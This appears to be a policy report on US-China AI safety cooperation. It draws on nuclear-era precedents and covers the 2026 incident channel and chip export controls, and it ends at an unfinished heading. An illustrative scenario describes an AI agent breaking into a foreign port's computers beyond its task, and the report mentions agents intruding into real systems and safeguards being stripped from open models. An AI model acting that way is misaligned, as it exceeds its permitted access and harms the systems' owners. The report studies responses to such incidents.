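In *The Cox Committee Report*, a 1999 Stanford study by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, Lawrence Livermore physicist Marco Di Capua describes the precautions taken in a program of exchanges with Chinese scientists. Officials from several departments approved every topic. Chinese visitors stayed out of areas where classified work took place, except the director's office. American scientists received counterintelligence briefings before and after each trip, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. The program never employed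 more than the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories, and each country paid its own costs.

Its main achievement was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, where scientists showed Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear material. They also published a primer on the subject in English and Chinese. Di Capua maintains that the exchanges never came close to involving information that could help China's weapons program.

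Both countries used the contacts to learn about each other. When five Americans toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990, before the formal program began, three of them worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that their hosts knew this. But the access had limits. While Hecker was visiting China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, China tested a new warhead design at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

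Hecker believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets. Chinese visitors saw how the Americans recruited scientists, checked computer models against experiments and combined basic research with weapons work. Chinese scientists also learned about these practices by studying at American universities and reading American publications. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratories along similar lines. If Hecker is right, the most valuable knowledge China gained was never classified, so protecting classified information would not have kept China from getting it.

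### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document showing that China possessed classified information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. In 1998 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which was investigating satellite launches, widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Its public report was 871 pages long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). Johnston and colleagues count only 35 pages on nuclear weapons, but those pages got most of the attention. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads, and it suggested that the laboratory exchanges had helped secrets leak.

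The central charge had some support. An American intelligence assessment, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2000), confirmed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. A separate review led by former senator Warren Rudman found that security at the laboratories was dismal.

Critics objected to how far the committee's claims went beyond this evidence. John Spratt, a committee member, said the report "reaches to make a point, and frankly, exaggerates", as quoted in *China Spy Report Is Melodrama* (1999). A senior intelligence official told reporters that "we can't determine how much they got" from espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the nuclear chapter of the Stanford study, argued that China could hardly field a new generation of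 warheads from stolen information without testing them. Cox's office published a rebuttal of his critique. Chinese officials denied that any spying had taken place, but Lewis Franklin, another contributor to the study, considered their denial false. People's Daily's *What Are the Coxs Exerting Themselves After?* (1999) presented the report as a lesson in "Cold War mentality".

The formal exchanges are hard to blame because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshops in 1996. Information could have leaked during earlier visits, but no investigator has shown that it did. Prosecutors never charged the best-known suspect, Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his treatment in custody. Hecker, Lee's former director, still considers the security violations egregious.

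China stole nuclear secrets, but there is no good evidence that it did so through the exchanges. The exchanges ended anyway. Chinese agencies began cancelling meetings in February 1999, and American officials discouraged further contact.

Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the exchanges. The general in charge of Chinese weapons research wanted a letter from Washington saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general's insistence was partly personal. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and scientists honoured for building the country's bomb found that even their relatives now thought they had copied others' work.

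Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear agencies went better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American experts helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries later opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Official work at the centre has since lapsed, but experts from both countries met there in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Hecker thinks some of the civilian improvements reached China's weapons sites, though he can no longer check.

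### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried typed messages instead of voice calls, which gave both sides time to translate and consider each message.

For the Moscow-Washington hotline, each government sent the other teleprinters that typed in the sender's alphabet. They encrypted messages with a commercially available Norwegian machine, so neither had to reveal how it protected its own secrets. The Soviet Union gained nothing it could use in a weapon and, at most, a quicker way to mislead an American president.

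President Johnson used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, he told Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders watching those aircraft might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. This is good evidence that the hotline could clear up a misunderstanding, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. It was less useful when the two governments disagreed about something they both understood. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He considered the reply misleading, and the Soviet troops stayed.

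A direct line also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had set up a telephone link in 2008. The AI incident channel could fail in the same way.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed one another. The American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required commanders to signal their manoeuvres, to keep well clear when following another vessel, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships.

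Officers from the American and Soviet navies met every year to review complaints. They did not have to reveal how their ships worked, because the rules covered conduct that both crews could see. The Soviet navy gained safer seas and perhaps some freedom to operate closer to American ships. The two navies could agree because both were losing time and equipment to encounters that served little military purpose.

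Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), judged that the agreement had made serious incidents less frequent. Relations were improving when the two countries signed it, which may account for some of the early progress. But the navies kept meeting after relations worsened over Afghanistan, which is harder to attribute to goodwill. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

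The United States and China adopted non-binding safety rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, so its pilots may have been trying to make the American crews uncomfortable. Safety rules work best for preventing accidents that neither government wants.

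### How well do these cases fit AI?

| Case | What the US shared | What the rival could gain | What made it possible or blocked it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, Soviet Union | Ideas, perhaps basic designs | Firmer control of its weapons | Simple device; scientists already in contact | Soviet-built controls |
| Locks, China and Pakistan | No lock technology | Firmer control, perhaps higher readiness | Blocked by legal doubts and distrust | Possible Russian help for China; Pakistan's own locks |
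| Laboratory exchanges | Methods for guarding material and monitoring treaties | Insight into how American laboratories work | Years of visits; tight American supervision | Collapse in 1999; some civilian work later |
| Hotline | Messages and ordinary teleprinters | A faster way to mislead | Fear after the Cuban crisis | Useful in 1967, less so in 1979 |
| Incidents at Sea | Rules and complaints | Safer operations at close quarters | Costly collisions for both navies | Fewer serious incidents; some deliberate ones |

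Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, are probably the most misleading precedent for AI, as well as the most tempting. Adding a lock to a Soviet missile did not increase its range. Many AI safety methods improve the model itself, so it is harder to share them without strengthening the recipient's AI. The closest equivalents to a lock are measures outside the model, such as controls on who can copy its parameters or a switch that cuts an agent off from the internet. Even these could encourage wider use of AI, just as American officials feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to deploy its nuclear weapons more widely.

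Stolen or shared knowledge also turns into capability much faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests when it stopped in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and Hecker thinks the smaller number still limits how sophisticated China's warheads can be. An AI developer that learns a better prompting method can try it the same day. Large training runs are slower and need scarce chips, so they are a little more like nuclear tests.

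Cooperation on AI is also less risky because China would learn less from it than it could have from the nuclear exchanges in 1994. Hecker notes that American scientists dealt with Russia's weapons laboratories as peers, whereas China had far more to learn from the Americans. But in AI, China trails the US by months, and its developers already publish strong models.

Governments owned nuclear weapons, so Kennedy could order locks for American warheads, and officials could decide exactly what the laboratories discussed. Today private companies own the leading AI models and most of the knowledge of how to build them. An American negotiator who promised to share a testing method might first have to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. Johnston and colleagues recount a similar concern from the 1980s, when advisers to Congress warned that technology was an awkward tool of foreign policy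 because private firms so often owned it.

Commercial incentives also weaken the motive for safety. A company can profit from leaving out a safeguard it fully understands, whereas no government benefits from an unauthorised nuclear launch.

AI researchers, however, know each other far better than nuclear scientists did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and a team there developed a method in 2015 that AI developers around the world adopted. These ties alone don't make cooperation on AI safety easy, because contact between officials is missing, as it was for China's nuclear scientists.

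Hecker's account also raises a doubt about RAND's advice to favour non-technical subjects, such as how to run a government testing institute. If China gained most from the nuclear contacts by learning how American institutions worked, then organisational advice can be valuable too. The risk seems smaller with AI testing, because running a testing institute is different from running a company that builds frontier models. But American officials should not assume that non-technical conversations are harmless.

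The Incidents at Sea agreement outlasted several crises, but a single scandal ended the laboratory exchanges, even though their security rules seem to have worked. One likely reason is that nobody could accuse the navies of giving away secrets by discussing how to avoid collisions. An exchange on AI testing would be easier to attack. American officials already accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models, and if a Chinese company made a sudden advance during the exchange, critics would blame the exchange even if it had contributed nothing.

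## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that each government should be able to warn the other of AI incidents through a direct channel. None of these agreements obliges either government to share technical knowledge, so they have done little to strengthen Chinese AI. Bessent has described a fourth agreement, on human involvement in other military decisions, but it does not appear in the Chinese account of the same meeting.

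### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint projects. Each government published its own account, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

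The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI rules. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. If so, Beijing could have been satisfied with holding the meeting even if it did not make AI safer.

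In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, and it is still the most specific limit on the use of AI that both have publicly confirmed. Agreeing to it gave away no technology. But the pledge is narrow. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president who believed the report and ordered a launch would still have kept the pledge. Neither government can check how the other's forces would make such a decision.

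The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, but Biden left office before it took place. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving the dialogue, and for more than a year the negotiations that touched on AI were mostly about chips.

That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American position varied between interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to set up guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some. Bessent was more definite and promised a protocol on best practices.

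### The September agreement

The dialogue began on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and afterwards said the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which is consistent with their having held earlier talks in Geneva. Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

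Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the last day of his visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

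The Chinese version followed on 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' passages on AI, which are nearly identical.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
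| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the term. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. Most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which doesn't exist yet, and under that definition the American text would cover almost nothing. The difference in wording could cause trouble if, for example, a small and cheap model were involved in a serious attack and one government argued that the channel didn't cover it.

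The agreement did not settle who should make the rules for AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but repeated its preference for the United Nations. Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Both governments can accept a channel for warnings despite this disagreement, but common rules for developers would be much harder to agree on.

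The two governments kept chip export controls out of the deal. Neither AI passage mentions them, nor does anything else on the Chinese list. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese observers still counted export controls and advanced chips among the "structural tensions" between the countries. This was a good result for Washington, which obtained the promise of a channel without offering China more compute in return.

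The AI dialogue is still linked to trade, however. The Commerce Ministry's ten outcomes include an arrangement for the dialogue alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and a longer trade truce. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue could suffer too.

The foreign ministry's text also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed this work on military communications. The ministry's sentence doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum could matter if a military AI system caused an accident, because neither government has said whether its armed forces will have access to the incident channel.

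### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a friendly meeting amid new friction over chips, which the Commerce Department had restricted further three days earlier.

Bessent made the claim about military decisions in a television interview the next day, and he described the agreement in several ways. According to AsiaOne, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

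If a commander approves an attack in the morning and a drone chooses its own targets that afternoon, the narrowest version of the commitment would allow it because a human was involved in starting the operation, but the broadest version would probably forbid it. Both countries are developing autonomous weapons, so military planners would need to know which version the presidents meant.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention any agreement on military AI. Xi's remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, but he had said similar things before, and they don't refer to the armed forces. The leaders may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general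 remark into a specific promise. Until China confirms Bessent's account, other governments and military planners should treat it as an American description of a conversation.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke about it in New York, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times took him to mean that the two countries would share testing methods and create the alert channel at a dialogue in Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming.

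After the summit, neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentioned a separate session on AI. English-language news coverage up to early December doesn't appear to mention one either, though Chinese officials may have described one in Chinese. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. The two governments had announced no testing methods, no working group and no opening date for the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

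The lack of this exchange affects the safety benefits more than the American lead. The two countries would have shared any testing methods through it. Without it, China has learned nothing that could improve its models, but Americans are also no better protected from those models.

### How an incident channel could work

Neither government has published a plan for the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes found in November that public statements also didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

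Many decisions remain. For example, suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into the port of Ningbo's computers while looking for shipping data, and is still running. The table describes one possible procedure for responding.

| Step | What could happen | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company finds that its agent has entered foreign computers without permission | The US proposed alerts for national security threats, without a published definition |
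| Report at home | The company tells a US government office within hours | Undecided in public |
| Sender | A duty officer in Washington contacts a counterpart in Beijing | Bessent wants each side to be able to warn about its own models, but neither side has named an office |
| Message | It identifies the affected computers, says when the break-in began and explains how to block the agent | Bessent wants warnings to be prompt, but their content is undecided in public |
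| Response | Beijing confirms receipt, alerts the port and sends back questions | Undecided in public |
| Follow-up | Washington confirms that the agent has stopped and later explains the cause | Undecided in public |

What triggers a report matters most, because it largely determines how much information the channel reveals. The two governments could agree to report events, such as an agent breaking into a foreign computer, or abilities, such as a new model that can break into most banks. Reporting abilities reveals much more and could spur a rival to build the same thing. The American phrase "national security threats" doesn't settle which kind to report, since a sufficiently capable model might count as a threat before it had done anything.

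Domestic incident reporting is easy to overlook, but an American duty officer can't warn Beijing about an agent that the US government doesn't know about. The company itself may not know about it for weeks, as in the Medicare case. The Chinese government may be better prepared because its AI regulations already require some incident reporting.

Bessent's idea that each side should warn about its own models works well for closed models, because the developer runs them on computers it controls and can check the records, but it works badly for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer probably won't know, and people in the hospital will be the first to notice. The channel would therefore also have to carry requests for help, so that American officials could ask whether the developer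 recognised the altered model or knew how to disrupt it.

This also means that the United States might send more warnings than it receives. Most leading American models are closed, so their developers can monitor how they behave, while many of the strongest Chinese models run on other people's machines, where their developers can't monitor them. Critics in Congress would probably treat this imbalance as a sign of Chinese bad faith, though it would be a poor measure of that.

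### What the messages should contain

In the Ningbo example, the port's engineers need to know which computers the agent has entered, what its traffic looks like and how to cut it off. They don't need to know which model it is, how the company trained it or what instructions it was following. A message limited to what the engineers need could let them stop the attack without teaching Chinese developers anything about building AI.

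If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the engineers need to know about the flaw to close it. Chinese intelligence could still use that information against American companies that hadn't yet closed the flaw. A Chinese warning to Washington would create the same risk for Chinese companies. The sender could reduce this risk by telling the software's maker at the same time, so that everyone received the fix quickly. But the warning would be most useful to both spies and the victim in the first few hours.

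The country receiving a warning can also reveal information by replying. If Beijing replies that the port has lost control of its cranes, American officials learn how badly a Chinese port copes with an intrusion. Chinese officials might therefore only confirm receipt. The warning would still work, provided someone passed it to the port.

Explaining the cause afterwards is riskier than giving the warning. A full explanation might describe how the agent planned its attack or why the company's safeguards failed, which could help another developer build a better agent. The explanation isn't urgent, so the two governments could leave it out at first or limit it to whether a human ordered the attack.

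### Silence, false alarms and distrust

A government that discovers an embarrassing incident may prefer to keep quiet. Let *c* be the cost of sending a warning, in embarrassment and lost secrets. Let *q* be the chance that the victim would trace the incident without a warning, and *D* the damage to the sender if that happened, including the danger that the victim would take the incident for a deliberate attack. Leaving aside any concern for the victim, a government warns if

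*qD* > *c*

If being caught after staying silent would hurt the government ten times as much as owning up, it should warn whenever the chance of being caught is above 10%. Improvements in China's ability to trace cyberattacks would therefore give American officials a stronger reason to be honest and make a misunderstanding less likely, so not every improvement should worry Washington. Better American tracing would have the same effect on Chinese officials. Under this formula, short messages also work better, because a form requiring a lot of technical detail would raise *c* and lead some governments to send nothing.

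Calls on the line can also go unanswered, as American officials found during the balloon crisis of 2023. An AI agent copying itself across a network would keep spreading while Beijing decided whether answering was politically acceptable. Requiring the duty officer to confirm receipt without waiting for permission would help, and regular test messages would show whether the rule was being followed.

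A low threshold for warnings causes the opposite problem. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies report 500 suspicious events a year to their government, of which ten are dangerous to China. A quick check catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Washington would then send about 34 warnings a year, and only 27% of them would be real. Chinese duty officers would soon stop treating them as urgent.

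If a day of investigation cut the share of harmless events that trigger a warning from 5% to 1%, Washington would send about 14 warnings, and 65% would be real. But every warning would arrive a day later, and an agent can do a lot in a day. The governments could avoid some of this trade-off by using two kinds of message, an early notice to be watchful and a confirmed warning to act. Nothing published so far suggests they have discussed this.

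Distrust is harder to design around. A government whose spies had just been caught in a foreign network would also say that one of its AI agents had entered by accident. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to suspect a cover story, particularly if the agent had entered a ministry's network rather than a port's. The sender can make its account more believable by giving details that the victim can check and by stopping the agent at once, though neither proves innocence. If the two governments have already handled several minor incidents honestly, the receiver can compare the new message with those.

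Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, therefore have a point when they say in their title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. If the two governments used a line only in emergencies, neither would know from experience whether the other told the truth. But frequent use also gives the rival more information, which is another reason to limit routine messages to events and leave out the abilities of new models.

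### What unofficial dialogues have contributed

Unofficial talks continued while the official ones were paused. The best known on advanced AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group met in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, during the 28 months between the official talks in Geneva and New York.

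Unlike the officials in Geneva, these scientists have issued joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called for governments to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for those authorities to prepare a common plan for severe ones.

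The Venice proposal resembles the incident channel and came two years before it, but this is weak evidence of influence because American officials could have found the idea elsewhere. Governments have used hotlines since 1963, and in the summer of 2026 American agents repeatedly broke into real computers, which made the need obvious. Neither government's September text credits an unofficial dialogue or includes the red lines, which would have required much more of developers than a warning does.

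The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of officials in both countries. In November 2023, the month after the second meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The private meetings may have shown officials that such talks were possible, but the two leaders were also trying to repair relations more broadly after the balloon crisis, and AI was one of several subjects they discussed.

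The nuclear statement is a similar case. The glossary that experts from Brookings and Tsinghua compiled may have helped officials understand each other. But the US government had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its nuclear decisions, so it didn't need unofficial experts to suggest the idea. The experts more likely helped on the Chinese side, by explaining what the Americans meant and why it was not a trick, though no public document confirms this.

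These dialogues have probably done more to prepare officials than to persuade them. They also carry little risk of capability spillover when they cover warnings and red lines, since the scientists publish what they agree on. But the scientists' meetings, though strong on technical knowledge, can't commit a government, and most other unofficial dialogues include few technical experts. An incident channel needs engineers, diplomats and round-the-clock duty officers, and neither government has said who they will be.

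## Do chip controls preserve a lead, and can they coexist with cooperation?

The September agreement left out chip export controls, although the US government relies on them more than on any other policy to keep the US lead in AI. The controls limit how much compute Chinese developers can buy, build or rent. They also apply to chips made abroad, because nearly all advanced AI chips, including those made by a Taiwanese company, depend on American designs, software or machinery.

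### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, grades AI chips by a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip gets through more operations when the numbers are shorter, so the multiplication puts different chips on the same scale. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

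TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

BIS also considers memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches data from its memory, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). When a model answers questions, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, so a chip with a modest TPP but fast memory can still run models well.

The current limits on chip sales to China come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It reviews applications for chips at or above either limit with a presumption of denial.

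| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The exporter has to certify that American customers won't wait longer because of the sale, and its shipments of that chip to China can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal, because the January policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China.

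If the United States restricted only chips, Chinese companies could make their own, so it also restricts chipmaking equipment. The most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China. Chinese factories can produce fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more equipment, along with the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries such as China.

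Rented compute was the biggest gap in American chip controls until November 2026. The rules mostly governed where chips went, so a Chinese developer could use chips in Singapore over the internet without importing any.

### From the first rule to the H200

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would instead seek "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In a later notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, BIS gave military and policing uses of AI as the reason, including electronic warfare and mass surveillance.

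The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and kept selling nearly the same chips to China. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set tiered licence requirements for chip exports worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April 2025 it also stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China, then allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Meanwhile, China's internet regulator summoned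 Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

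Few H200s reached Chinese customers. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, shipments to them made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its American licences allowed. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

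### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the details.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on Chinese customers later. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future shipments. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating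 there. It formally repeals most of the Biden framework, including the control on model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. If one Chinese developer rented that many and got 40% of their theoretical speed, it could train a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months. Training one with as much compute as Grok 4 would take more than 50 years. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business and modest training runs. A developer could also rent from several separate data centres, which would be awkward for training a single model but would work well for serving customers.

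Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the controls while he was leading the AI talks with Beijing.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. According to the article, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. The article also says some US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

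### The bills in Congress

The scandal also helped three export-control bills that had been in Congress for months. White House officials were already giving congressional staff their views on such measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The three measures have no legal force until the defence bill becomes law.

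The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsor wanted two years, but negotiators shortened the period in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report on Senator Jim Banks' website. Export license applications for Blackwells are already presumed to be denied, so the ban would barely change what Chinese companies can buy. It would, however, prevent the president from allowing sales, which Trump might otherwise do, since he dropped similar objections to the H20 and H200.

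According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale of less advanced chips did not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. Faisal reports that Congress would also get 30 days to block a licence.

The Match Act would give allies 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. Tracking could expose smugglers, but it may deter legal buyers in China. China's regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip.

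Beijing has denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How much compute does China have?

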